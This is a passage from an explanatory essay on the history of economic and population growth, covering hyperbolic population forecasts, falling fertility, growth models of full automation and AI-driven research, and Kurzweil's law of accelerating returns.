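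If the Industrial Revolution was a one-off transition, the record gives no particular reason to expect another. Growth might continue at its present rate, or it might fall. One participant in the discussion suggested that the number of transformative inventions may be limited, and that people may have already made most of them. Garfinkel concludes only that there is less reason to expect a growth explosion than the hyperbolic model suggests.

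Christiano defends the smooth acceleration but summarises its forecast as "maybe, maybe not". He considers that an important change from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past. It mainly leads him to look at what is happening in technology instead of trying to settle the question from the growth curve.

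## The fall in fertility and the end of the acceleration

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, forecast that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They had fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 estimates of population between the time of Christ and 1958:

population = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

On this curve, the annual growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left before population becomes infinite. The scale effect, B, is 1/0.99, or about 1.01, so the growth rate in this forecast is almost exactly proportional to population.

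| Year | Forecast population (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Annual growth on the forecast curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2023 | 46.9 | 8.1 | 26% |

For more than thirty years, world population stayed above the forecast. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two follow-up articles from *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms found that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, about halfway between the forecast's publication and the doomsday it predicted.

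By then population growth had been slowing for a quarter of a century. The slowdown showed up later in total population than in the growth rate because the total had started the period above the curve. With B = 1, the time left before the singularity is one divided by the growth rate, so growth of about 2.1% a year in the late 1960s implied a singularity around 2015. Growth of about 0.9% in 2023 implies one in the 2130s, and the date moves later whenever growth falls.

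Demographers did better than the 1960 curve by projecting births and deaths separately. In 1984 the United Nations (UN) projected when population would reach 8 billion and was right to within a few months, according to [Re]Group's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*, a newsletter about the UN. The 1960 curve reaches 8 billion in 2003, nineteen years too early. But the UN had 24 more years of data, which included the start of the slowdown.

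### What the forecasters meant seriously

The exact day was a joke. Yakovenko (2025) explains in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The estimate of 2026.87 does fall in mid-November, but its margin of error was five and a half years either way. Even that margin was probably too narrow, because in the interactive version of the equation on the web page *End of the world in 2026?*, a singularity around 2100 also fits reasonably well if the exponent rises from 0.99 to 1.17.

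Nor did von Foerster expect an infinite population. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he was using the equation to attract attention to the dangers of accelerating growth. He wanted societies to hold their population at a chosen level, for example by heavily taxing families with more than two children. (He had three, as TIME pointed out.)

Von Foerster and his colleagues justified their curve by arguing that people, unlike animals in a crowded habitat, could escape competition for food by communicating and cooperating. They concluded that food technology would keep up with population, as it had for two thousand years, and that crowding rather than food shortages would become the problem. Their reasoning did not include any tendency for people to want fewer children as they became richer.

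They calculated that the birth rate would have to fall to about half its 1960 level to keep population constant. Something close to this happened, as world fertility fell from 4.97 births per woman in 1950–55 to 2.47 in 2015–20. China restricted family size by law, but fertility also fell steeply in countries that never did so.

### The demographic transition

A demographic transition usually begins when death rates fall. Better food, clean water and medicine keep more children alive, while parents keep having as many as before, so the population grows quickly. Birth rates fall later, sometimes after several generations, and growth slows again. Rich countries went through most of this between the late nineteenth century and the middle of the twentieth. In much of Asia, Africa and Latin America, death rates fell sharply only in the twentieth century, and the resulting growth pushed the world's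 population growth rate to its peak in the 1960s.

Population can keep growing for decades after families become small, because the many women born when families were large are still having children. The number of births worldwide peaked in 2012, at 146 million, more than forty years after the population growth rate peaked.

The economists Oded Galor and David Weil offered an explanation that grows out of the ideas feedback itself. In their *Population, Technology, and Growth* (2000), a larger population speeds up technical progress, as it does in Kremer's model. Faster progress then makes education more valuable, because educated people cope better with unfamiliar techniques. Parents respond by having fewer children and educating each of them for longer. In simplified notation, the number of children per parent is

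n = m / (r + q)

where m is the share of a parent's time that goes to children, r is the time it takes to raise one child without schooling, and q is the extra time spent on each child's education. If m is 30% and r is 10%, a parent has three children when q is zero. If education takes another 10% of the parent's time per child, the number falls to 1.5.

Income does not appear in the formula because two effects cancel out. Higher wages make children more affordable, but they also increase the pay parents lose for each hour away from work. The effects cancel only for parents who have enough to live on. Poorer parents must first work long enough to feed themselves, so a rise in their income frees time for children. The model therefore starts as a Malthusian economy and leaves that state once progress is fast enough to make schooling worthwhile.

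Galor and Weil had proposed another cause in *The Gender Gap, Fertility, and Growth* (1996). Machines make physical strength less valuable compared with mental work, so women's wages rise relative to men's. If mothers do most of the childcare, this raises the cost of a child more than it raises the family's income.

Both explanations fit the broad association between growth and small families, but neither fully explains the timing. French fertility began to fall in the late eighteenth century, well before France industrialised. Fertility has also fallen surprisingly far in recent years in countries that are not rich. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* describes a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who report 0.87 births per woman in Thailand in 2025, 1.01 in Colombia and 1.35 in Iran. They consider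 housing costs, social norms and smartphones, among other causes, and find none sufficient. They suggest, while calling the idea speculative, that modern societies have made large families more expensive and childlessness less of a disadvantage.

The argument about growth depends only on the observation that higher output no longer leads people to have more children, not on any particular explanation of small families. The evidence for this observation is very strong.

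### When population might peak

The UN's latest population projections are still those in *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), because budget cuts have delayed the next edition until 2027. The 2024 edition draws on 1,910 censuses, according to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*. Its central projection is that world population will reach 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly, to 10.2 billion in 2100. It projects fertility of 2.23 births per woman in 2026.

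Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think this is too high because it misses recent falls in countries including Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines. They estimate that world fertility is at most 2.19, just under the 2.20 they calculate is needed to keep population stable in the long run. The usual figure of 2.1 is too low for the world because it assumes low mortality and a normal ratio of boys to girls. They acknowledge that the gap between 2.19 and 2.20 is smaller than the likely error. If current trends continue, they expect population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. The UN has already lowered its projection for 2100 by about a billion people since 2015.

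Yakovenko, a physicist, expects a much earlier peak, in 2030. He plots one divided by population, which falls in a straight line when population follows a hyperbola with B = 1. The line is nearly straight from 1800 to 2000, and it would reach zero, meaning infinite population, in 2030. So with 65 more years of data he gets almost the same singularity as von Foerster and his colleagues. After 2000 the points bend away from the line, and he turns the singularity into a peak:

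population = C / √((2030 − year)² + 32²)

where C is 2.63 × 10^11. Long before 2030 the 32 makes little difference, and the formula is close to a hyperbola. Near 2030 it stops the denominator from reaching zero. Population peaks at 8.23 billion and then falls as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion in 2062.

The formula puts the peak at the date of the old singularity and makes the decline a mirror image of the rise, whatever happens to births and deaths. It already looks wrong about the height of the peak, because the UN's population estimate passed the formula's maximum of 8.23 billion in 2025. Yakovenko fitted the formula to World Bank figures, which are slightly lower, but the world is adding about 70 million people a year, so those figures would pass the maximum in 2026. He accepts that the peak could come a decade or two later than 2030.

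In 1996 the physicist Sergei Kapitza adjusted the same hyperbola differently and reached a different forecast. He proposed that yearly additions to population, rather than population itself, would peak near the singularity, after which the total would level off. He expected that peak around 2007 and later moved it to 2000, when additions had already started to fall. The hyperbola shows that something must change before its singularity, but identifying what will change requires information about families.

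Yakovenko also finds that no single hyperbola fits the whole record. Until around 1693, population follows a slower curve with its singularity in 3130. It then switches to the faster one, and the number of people added each year roughly quadruples. This is weak evidence for a separate break around the Industrial Revolution, because his early figures come from HYDE and have the weaknesses of the older compilations.

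### World output since the 1960s

Output growth stopped rising at about the same time as population growth. The output figures below are Roodman's, and the population figures are rounded. The last column is output growth minus population growth, which is roughly the growth of income per person.

| Period | Output growth | Population growth | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 4.7% | 1.8% | 2.9% |
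| 1960–1970 | 5.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 1970–1980 | 3.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.1% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| 1990–2000 | 3.1% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 2000–2010 | 3.9% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| 2010–2019 | 3.6% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

Falling fertility cannot have caused most of the initial slowdown. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, output growth fell by 1.9 percentage points, and slower growth in income per person accounts for 1.7 of them. Any resulting shortage of inventors would have come later, because a child born in 1970 would not have joined a laboratory until the 1990s. More likely causes are the oil shocks, the end of the rapid recovery in Europe and Japan after the Second World War, and a slowdown in productivity that economists have never fully explained. Income growth recovered after 2000, largely because of China and India, while population growth kept falling.

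Fertility is a more plausible explanation for why growth did not keep rising afterwards. If richer families had more children, the fast growth of the 1950s and 1960s would have produced a much larger generation of workers and inventors, and then even faster growth.

### Did the theory predict the break?

Kremer's equations suggest that the acceleration of population had to end. With land's share of output at a third, technology that improves by more than 1% a year raises income per person even when population grows by 3% a year, which is about as fast as large populations have ever grown for long. Christiano has suggested that technology eventually overtook population in this way.

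This would stop growth from accelerating even if parents never chose smaller families, as long as φ is below 1. When population grows at a constant rate, technology settles at a growth rate of

population growth / (1 − φ)

With φ at 0.5 and population growing 3% a year, the limit on growth is 6% a year. Smaller families lower it further. In Kremer's 1993 model, population growth declines once incomes are high enough, and Galor and Weil later derived the decline from parents' choices. So someone who believes in the feedback can say it accounts for both the long acceleration and its end.

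The less favourable interpretation is that researchers repaired the theory after its forecast failed. The curve that von Foerster and his colleagues published included no fall in fertility, and the models that include one came decades after population growth had peaked. With enough freedom to make such changes, one could defend almost any extrapolation.

This repair is easier to defend than most, however, because demographers identified the demographic transition independently of hyperbolic models. Warren Thompson described the pattern in 1929 and Frank Notestein developed the idea in the 1940s, so the 1960 forecast left out a trend that specialists already knew about. The transition also affects the link from output to population, which the feedback depends on.

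Smaller families alone don't reconcile the theory with the end of the acceleration, though. Population has kept growing since 1960, so technology should now be improving over two and a half times as fast as it was then, unless ideas are also getting harder to find. That is a separate assumption, and how quickly ideas are getting harder to find is uncertain.

The plateau also does not favour the feedback between output and population over Garfinkel's hypothesis of a one-off transition. If growth rose once because societies industrialised, it should level off when the change is complete, whatever happens to fertility. The argument about AI uses the end of the acceleration almost as an experiment, in which growth stopped speeding up because higher output no longer led to more people. It is weaker evidence than an experiment would be, because it happened only once and much else changed during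 the same century.

### 1880 or the 1960s

The date of the break in the loop also fits poorly with later growth. Davidson puts it near 1880, when fertility in the richer countries began to fall, but world growth continued to accelerate for about eighty years. World population growth had tripled by the 1950s, and world output growth had more than doubled by the 1960s.

The two dates are compatible if they refer to different groups of people. Until recently, almost all research took place in a few rich countries, where families became smaller after 1880 and growth in income per person has been fairly steady, averaging about 1.7% a year in the United States since 1820. World growth could still speed up because other countries were adopting existing techniques, which can be much quicker than inventing them. Vaccines, antibiotics and insecticides also reduced deaths in countries that were still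 poor, so much of the population growth after 1945 was not a response to higher output.

That is a sensible account of the twentieth century, but it makes the theory harder to test. Its defenders count everyone in the world as a potential inventor for the period before 1800, but have to count mainly the people of the leading economies for the period after 1880, so someone applying Kremer's model in 1900 would not have known which population to use.

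### From acceleration to stagnation

If more people produce more ideas, a shrinking population should produce fewer. The same theory that gives explosive growth when output raises population therefore predicts stagnation when population falls permanently. Charles Jones worked this out in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), using the equation for invention that Kremer had borrowed from him. Economists who study long-run growth had usually assumed a constant or growing population.

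Suppose that technology is now improving at a rate a, and that the number of researchers falls by a fraction d each year, in proportion to population. New ideas keep coming, but fewer of them each year, and all the future progress adds up to a finite amount. The final level of technology is today's level multiplied by

(1 + (1 − φ)·a/d)^(1/(1 − φ))

If technology now improves by 2% a year and income per person rises in proportion to it, the formula gives these results:

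| Returns to research (φ) | Final income if population falls 1% a year | Final income if population falls 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 times today's | 55 times today's |
| 0.5 | 4 times today's | 9 times today's |
| −2.1 | 1.9 times today's | 2.3 times today's |

The bottom row uses the value of φ that corresponds to the American research data. With that value, income per person would never double again if population fell by 1% a year, a rate that halves population about every seventy years. Jones calls this outcome an "Empty Planet", because living standards stop improving while population keeps falling towards zero. If population grows instead, both living standards and population rise without limit.

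This is a forecast for the distant future, since population has not yet peaked and the number of researchers can keep growing after it does. Only a small share of people work in research, and many talented people in poorer countries still have no chance to. Jones has stressed how much growth has come from a rising share of researchers and from better education. Those sources can last for decades, but the share of people in research can't exceed 100%. His result also requires fertility to stay below replacement indefinitely. Groups that keep having large families would make up more and more of the population, which might eventually grow again.

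The forecast makes the theory testable. If population shrinks, research employment stops growing, and income per person still rises by 2% a year for another century, it will be hard to maintain that the number of people limits the supply of ideas.

### Why steady growth is hard to explain

Roodman's work on unstable economies suggests that acceleration is the normal case and that constant growth, which economists often treat as normal, needs a special explanation because it requires a precise balance.

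In the equation for invention, if the number of researchers never changes, technology keeps improving at a constant rate only if φ is exactly 1. Suppose it starts out improving by 2% a year. If φ is 0.9, growth falls to 1.4% after two hundred years. If φ is 1.1, it rises to 3.3% over the same period and reaches a singularity three hundred years after that. If φ is 0.5, growth falls to 0.7% after two hundred years, and if φ is 1.5, it reaches a singularity after only one hundred.

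Jones's theory avoids this problem by assuming that φ is below 1 and that population grows steadily. But if the theory applied to the United States alone, the fourfold fall in population growth since the 1820s would have cut growth in income per person from 1.7% to roughly 0.4% a year, but it did not. World population does not fit either, because its growth rate rose for more than a century and then fell, while income growth in the United States did neither.

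The usual explanation is that other sources of growth increased as population growth fell. Americans spent more years in school, a larger share of them worked in research, and scientists in Europe and later Asia gave them more ideas to use. These trends are well documented, but the theory doesn't explain why together they kept growth so steady for two hundred years. In Jones's account, the balance is temporary. When the share of people in research stops rising, growth will move towards the population growth rate divided by 1 − φ, which is zero once the population stops growing.

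## How AI could restart the feedback between output and ideas

Extra output stopped leading to more people when fertility fell. If machines could do everything that workers and researchers do, building more of them would have the same effect that raising more children once had. Davidson argues that growth would then accelerate again.

### Which inputs grow with output

In Davidson's account, an input accumulates if higher output leads to more of it. Labour accumulated until fertility fell. Capital (buildings, tools and machines) and technology still accumulate, but by themselves they have not kept growth accelerating.

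A standard formula for output shows why more machines cannot make up for a lack of people:

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Here A is technology, K is capital, L is labour, and α is capital's share of output, which economists commonly put at about a third. At that value, doubling the number of machines without adding workers raises output by only 26%. Each extra machine adds less than the one before, because the workers are already busy with the machines they have.

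Technology could offset this if extra output bought extra research. Today that is difficult because people do the research, and a bigger budget partly just raises their pay. But suppose that money could buy research as easily as it buys machines. When output doubles, society can then double both its capital and its research effort. Doubling capital multiplies output by 2^α. Doubling research effort eventually multiplies technology, and so output, by 2^(1/(1−φ)), where φ is the returns to research. Growth accelerates if the two effects together more than double output, which for φ below 1 means that

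α + 1/(1 − φ) > 1

With α at a third and φ at −2.1, the value that fits American research data, the left side is 0.66 and growth does not accelerate. Under full automation, machines also supply the labour, so output becomes A·K, α rises to 1 and the left side rises to 1.32. In this simple version, growth accelerates for any value of φ, because capital alone keeps the economy growing steadily and every improvement in technology makes it grow faster.

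If φ were 0.5, as Jones assumed when he simulated the distant past, the left side would exceed 1 even now. Growth in the leading economies has not accelerated, so either φ is below 0.5 or more spending cannot effectively increase research as long as people have to do it.

Land and other fixed resources make the condition stricter. If their share of output is f, α can rise only to 1 − f, and the condition becomes 1 − φ < 1/f. This is the condition for hyperbolic growth in Kremer's model, with machines in place of people. Evidence that feedback through population accelerated growth in the past is therefore also evidence that research is productive enough for feedback through machines to do the same, provided φ has not fallen much since. But no past technology replaced human labour in general, so the historical record cannot support the premise that AI will.

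Davidson also considers growth models that economists designed to explain the steady growth of recent times. When he changes one assumption, so that capital can substitute very effectively for labour, these models typically predict explosive growth too. This argument does not depend on ancient history. Most of the published forecasts of world output to 2100 that he examined take future labour and technology as given, often using UN population projections, so AI cannot speed up growth in them unless the forecaster assumes it will.

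### A year-by-year example

Imagine an economy in which 100 machines do all the work. Each year their owners consume most of the output, replace the machines that wear out and build some new ones. At the starting level of technology, which is 1, they add 10 machines for every 100 they have. The machines also do research, and every 100 of them add 0.02 to the level of technology each year, however high it already is (so φ is 0):

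machines next year = machines × (1 + 0.1 × technology)

technology next year = technology + 0.0002 × machines

After one year there are 110 machines and the technology level is 1.02, so output has grown by 12.2%. In the second year, the better technology lets the owners add 10.2% more machines and the larger stock of machines does more research, so output grows by 12.6%.

The table compares this economy with two others that start with the same output and invest the same share of it, but have no technical progress. In one, machines do all the production. The other still needs human workers, whose number is fixed, and has α = 1/3.

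| | People still needed, technology fixed | Machines do all production, technology fixed | Machines do production and research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in year 1 | 3.2% | 10% | 12.2% |
| Growth in year 5 | 2.6% | 10% | 13.9% |
| Growth in year 10 | 2.1% | 10% | 17.3% |
| Growth in year 15 | 1.7% | 10% | 23.2% |
| Growth in year 20 | 1.5% | 10% | 35.3% |
| Output after 20 years | 1.5 times | 6.7 times | 36 times |

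With automated research, growth passes Davidson's threshold of 30% in year 19. If φ is −2.1 instead of 0, growth still rises, but only to 21% by year 20. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economists' models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) draw the same distinction between automating production, which raises the growth rate, and automating research, which makes growth accelerate.

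The starting rates in the example are invented. The pace of a real machine economy would depend heavily on how long its machines took to produce new machines worth as much as themselves, and nobody can measure that before the machines exist.

### Tasks that machines cannot do

The example assumes that machines can do everything. In a 2017 paper on AI and growth, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examined what happens when they can't. Most products require many different tasks, and plenty of one does not make up for a shortage of another. A hospital with unlimited free diagnoses still needs nurses. As automated tasks become cheap, the remaining ones account for more and more of the cost, and their slow improvement limits growth in the whole economy.

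Suppose that only people can do a tenth of the tasks, measured by their share of costs at the start. One simple formula in which tasks are hard to substitute for each other is

output = 1 / (0.9/m + 0.1/h)

where m is the amount of work done on automated tasks and h is the amount done on human tasks. Both start at 1, and so does output. If machines multiply m by 100 and h stays the same, output rises only 9.2 times. No amount of machine work can raise it more than tenfold.

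| Increase in automated work | Output if people must do 25% of tasks | Output if 10% | Output if 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 9.2 | 50 |
| 1,000 times | 4.0 | 9.9 | 91 |
| Without limit | 4 | 10 | 100 |

These limits are too strict if people who lose their jobs to machines move into the remaining tasks. With ten times as many people doing the human tasks, the limit in the 10% column would be 100.

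A ceiling on output also doesn't rule out explosive growth on the way there. A tenfold rise over ten years is growth of 26% a year, while the same rise over forty years is 6% a year. So the speed of automation matters as well as the number of tasks left unautomated.

The comparison with the past is weakest on bottlenecks. An extra person could do anything that people do, so population growth increased the supply of every kind of human work at once. Land was the main input that people could not increase, and if the long acceleration was real, better technology overcame that limit. AI may instead multiply some kinds of work and leave others as scarce as before, which has no close parallel in the history of population growth.

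### Is explosive growth a knife-edge result?

Critics often object that explosive models rely on knife-edge assumptions, so a small change in them would eliminate the explosive growth. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, explains that growth economists have not taken unbounded growth seriously, partly because it seemed to require research without diminishing returns. Full automation removes that requirement. With φ at −2.1, the condition on α and φ holds whenever α is above about 0.68, so capital would need to account for roughly two-thirds of output, not all of it.

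However, capital's share could fall back as machines become plentiful. Nordhaus therefore focuses on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers switch from labour to capital when capital gets cheaper. If the elasticity is above 1, computers and software take a growing share of income as they improve, and growth rises without limit. If it is below 1, their share shrinks and growth slows to the pace of whatever cannot be replaced. (The formula for human tasks has an elasticity of 0.5.) Nordhaus found that estimates for the whole economy are close to 1 and cannot be reliably distinguished from it.

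That sounds like a knife edge, but over a few decades the exact value matters less than the theory suggests. If people must do a tenth of the tasks and the elasticity is 0.9, the ceiling on output is a billion times its starting level instead of ten times. Above 1, the explosion can take a long time to arrive. Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant number of workers and technology that makes capital 10% more productive every year. Growth ran off the top of his chart only after about 70 years. (Wages grew enormously too, even though workers received almost none of the total.)

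Existing estimates of the elasticity may also be a poor guide to AI, because they describe machines that could do only certain jobs. The elasticity would presumably change if machines could do the rest.

Nordhaus's simulation has no feedback from output to ideas, since technology improves by the same percentage every year regardless of the economy's size. Growth still explodes because machines make more machines. Someone could therefore reject the hyperbolic account of history and still expect explosive growth from sufficiently capable machines.

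### Even odds this century

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments on both sides in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even in *Explosive Growth from AI*, their summary for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. They evaluated around a dozen objections and considered many of them weak. For example, they think energy use could grow a thousandfold, and cities could cover about a hundred times as much land, before reaching physical limits.

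Erdil and Besiroglu take regulation more seriously. Training an advanced AI system requires so much computing power that governments could find and restrict the largest projects. They doubt that governments would hold back AI indefinitely, given the rewards for using it and the falling cost of developing it. They also see little evidence that anyone could have stopped the spread of farming or industry for long, but we can learn little about modern regulators from two cases in such different societies.

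Automation might also be slow. They estimate that full automation would need at most about ten billion times as much computation as AI systems use when they first begin to affect the economy. Better hardware and more efficient software could provide that increase in less than forty years, and in simple models automation over forty years still greatly speeds up growth. Even so, they count the possibility that automation takes a century or more among the strongest arguments against explosive growth.

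Another of their main objections concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their users intend. If people cannot trust the systems to work unsupervised, human labour remains a bottleneck. Erdil and Besiroglu think that leaving about a quarter of tasks to people could prevent explosive growth if tasks are hard to substitute for each other. The table of human tasks includes this case, in which output never rises more than fourfold. They also allow for bottlenecks that nobody has thought of and for research difficulty rising faster than they expect, though they consider the latter unlikely to be decisive.

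The even-odds figure is a judgment, not the output of a model. It covers both whether machines will replace most human labour this century and whether explosive growth would follow, but the growth models bear only on the second question. *Explosive growth from AI automation* reports a lower estimate from Davidson, a tentative 30% chance of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI is developed.

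Economists who answered a broader question gave much lower forecasts. In the most comprehensive survey that Davidson could find in 2021, the experts forecast, on average, that world output per person would grow 2.1% a year up to 2100. All of them gave a 90% chance that growth would average less than 5%. Davidson points out that the survey included data only for the twentieth century, did not mention AI and had no questions about outcomes the experts considered very unlikely. The respondents rated their own expertise on the question at 6 out of 10.

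### When AI improves AI

AI could start to accelerate its own development long before it could run a whole economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models several fields of research that help one another, so that better software, for instance, speeds up work on computer chips. Higher output also funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, automating all software research and just 5% of research in other fields leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads quickly enough. However, the simulation assumes full automation of software research, so the six years are not a forecast from today.

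In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine whether AI progress would now speed up even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for this self-sustaining acceleration, although it appears to be getting stronger.

Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency has tripled each year while research effort has also tripled. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests of AI systems. On their figures, tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. Each further tripling has taken three times as much research, so for the loop to sustain itself, a model that scores 7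 points higher must make research about three times as productive, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

To estimate the actual gain, they use a survey in which engineers at the AI company Anthropic said its Claude models made them about four times as productive. The best model in the comparison scored 16 points more than one from February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, 7 extra points would less than double research productivity.

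Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gain, which would put the feedback further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the most recent models may have added more per point than earlier ones. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months. Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in an informal note for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

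Others are more confident that AI progress would accelerate once AI does the research. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by the research organisation Forethought, finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers working on it has grown. In a related piece, Forethought estimates a chance of about 50% that software improvements alone could sustain an acceleration, about 65% for improvements in chip technology alone, and about 80% for the production of more chips alone. These estimates concern fully automated research, so they do not directly contradict Cunningham and colleagues, who consider today's partial automation. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion? (2026)* argues that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it.

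Even full automation may not be enough, because researchers also need computing power to test ideas, and experiments could become the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI might improve rapidly at a narrow set of tasks whose results computers can check, such as coding and mathematics, but more slowly at the work that makes up most of the economy. In that case, faster AI progress might not accelerate GWP.

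The long-run record does little to settle these questions. If one accepts Kremer's explanation, it is evidence that feedback between people and ideas can outweigh the rising difficulty of research. But the strength of the feedback inside an AI company depends on how quickly software improves and how much computing power experiments require, and ancient population figures contain no information about either.

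### Signs in the economy

Nordhaus proposed tests of whether an economic singularity, which he defines as growth above 20% a year, is approaching. When he applied them to American data up to about 2015, two were weakly positive and the other four were negative or ambiguous. Productivity, for example, was growing by only about 1% a year. He projected that if the two positive trends continued, capital's share of income would reach 80%, the level at which growth takes off in his simulation, around 2100, give or take twenty years. The share of information capital, such as computers and software, would take more than a century to reach the same level.

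He also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards products that were quickly becoming cheaper, which could raise growth even if production methods stayed the same. Consumers were shifting slightly away from these products, which reduced consumption growth by about 0.1% a year.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now keeps a similar set of tests up to date. As of July 2026, two of its 12 indicators gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab has found "no decisive evidence" so far.

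| Test | Nordhaus (data to about 2015) | Stanford (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital substitutes easily for labour | Ambiguous | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing faster than output | Negative | Not tracked |
| Information capital is a growing share of all capital | Positive | Mild or strong, depending on the measure |
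| Official figures miss fast productivity growth | Negative | Not tracked |

The two strong results are weaker evidence than the label suggests. Stanford compares each recent figure with the level its trend had reached in 2010, so a series that has kept rising as before can count as evidence. Capital's share and the share of software and research in business assets were both already rising. The lab also dropped Nordhaus's test of whether capital grows faster than output, because better machines might produce more output per unit of capital. This happens in the year-by-year example, where output grows faster than the number of machines.

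Commentators disagree about recent American productivity. Fortune (2026) published an argument that productivity is reviving, and quoted the economist Stephen Brown, who thinks AI is contributing a lot because output in information and communication industries rose while employment there fell. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, a reprint from *The Economist*, estimates that productivity grew about 1.9% in 2025, slightly below the long-run average of 2%. It also cites an estimate by Jason Furman of Harvard University that data centres and related investment accounted for roughly 90% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. Building a data centre adds to output immediately, even if its AI systems never make anyone more productive.

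Firms expect modest gains. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under half a percent a year. The IMF forecasts that world growth in 2026 and 2027 will be in line with recent decades.

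The full-automation model predicts ordinary growth for as long as people still do most of the work, so these figures are at most weak evidence against it. They are also not much use as an early warning. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement (2026)* uses a mathematical model to show that the feedback in AI research can become self-amplifying before progress visibly accelerates, and that progress can be fast without such feedback.

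One of Stanford's indicators comes closer to measuring the feedback loop. For each dollar spent on electronics, the lab calculates how much goes to the owners of capital and how much to workers, across the whole supply chain. If machines could build more machines without human labour, capital's share would approach 100%. So far that share has stayed flat or fallen slightly.

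## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil also expects AI to transform civilisation within a few decades, but he argues from the history of technology rather than of population and output. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he claims that evolutionary processes speed up because each stage produces better tools for the next.

Kurzweil counts biological evolution as the start of the process. The first cells took billions of years to develop, the new body plans of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Technology continued the trend. Early steps such as fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years. Around 1000 CE a major change took a century or two, and by 2001 it took only a few years.

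Kurzweil estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century should bring about as much progress as 20,000 years at the rate in the year 2000. This total applies the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800 years. Nobody can check either figure, because Kurzweil gives no way to measure a year of progress.

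Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, divides the history of the universe into six epochs, which begin with physics and chemistry and lead to a merger of human intelligence with technology. He predicts that the Singularity, a period of change too fast for unaided people to follow, will come in 2045. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps that date and his older forecast of human-level AI by 2029. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay critical of Kurzweil, quotes his prediction that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI.

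### One S-curve after another

Kurzweil accepts that no single technology improves exponentially for long. Each follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, and levelling off as it nears its limits. According to his law, engineers then switch to a different technology with higher limits, and the successive S-curves together look like one continuing exponential.

Kurzweil's main example is the amount of calculation that $1,000 buys. He plotted 49 machines from the twentieth century, which used five technologies in succession: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The time this amount took to double fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966 and about one year by 2001. Moore's law describes only the integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019, and thought that three-dimensional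 circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would replace them.

Critics of exponential forecasts often compare them to rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until they ran short of food. Kurzweil replies that technology creates its own resources, because each generation of tools helps design the next. He expects matter and energy to limit computing eventually, but not in this century.

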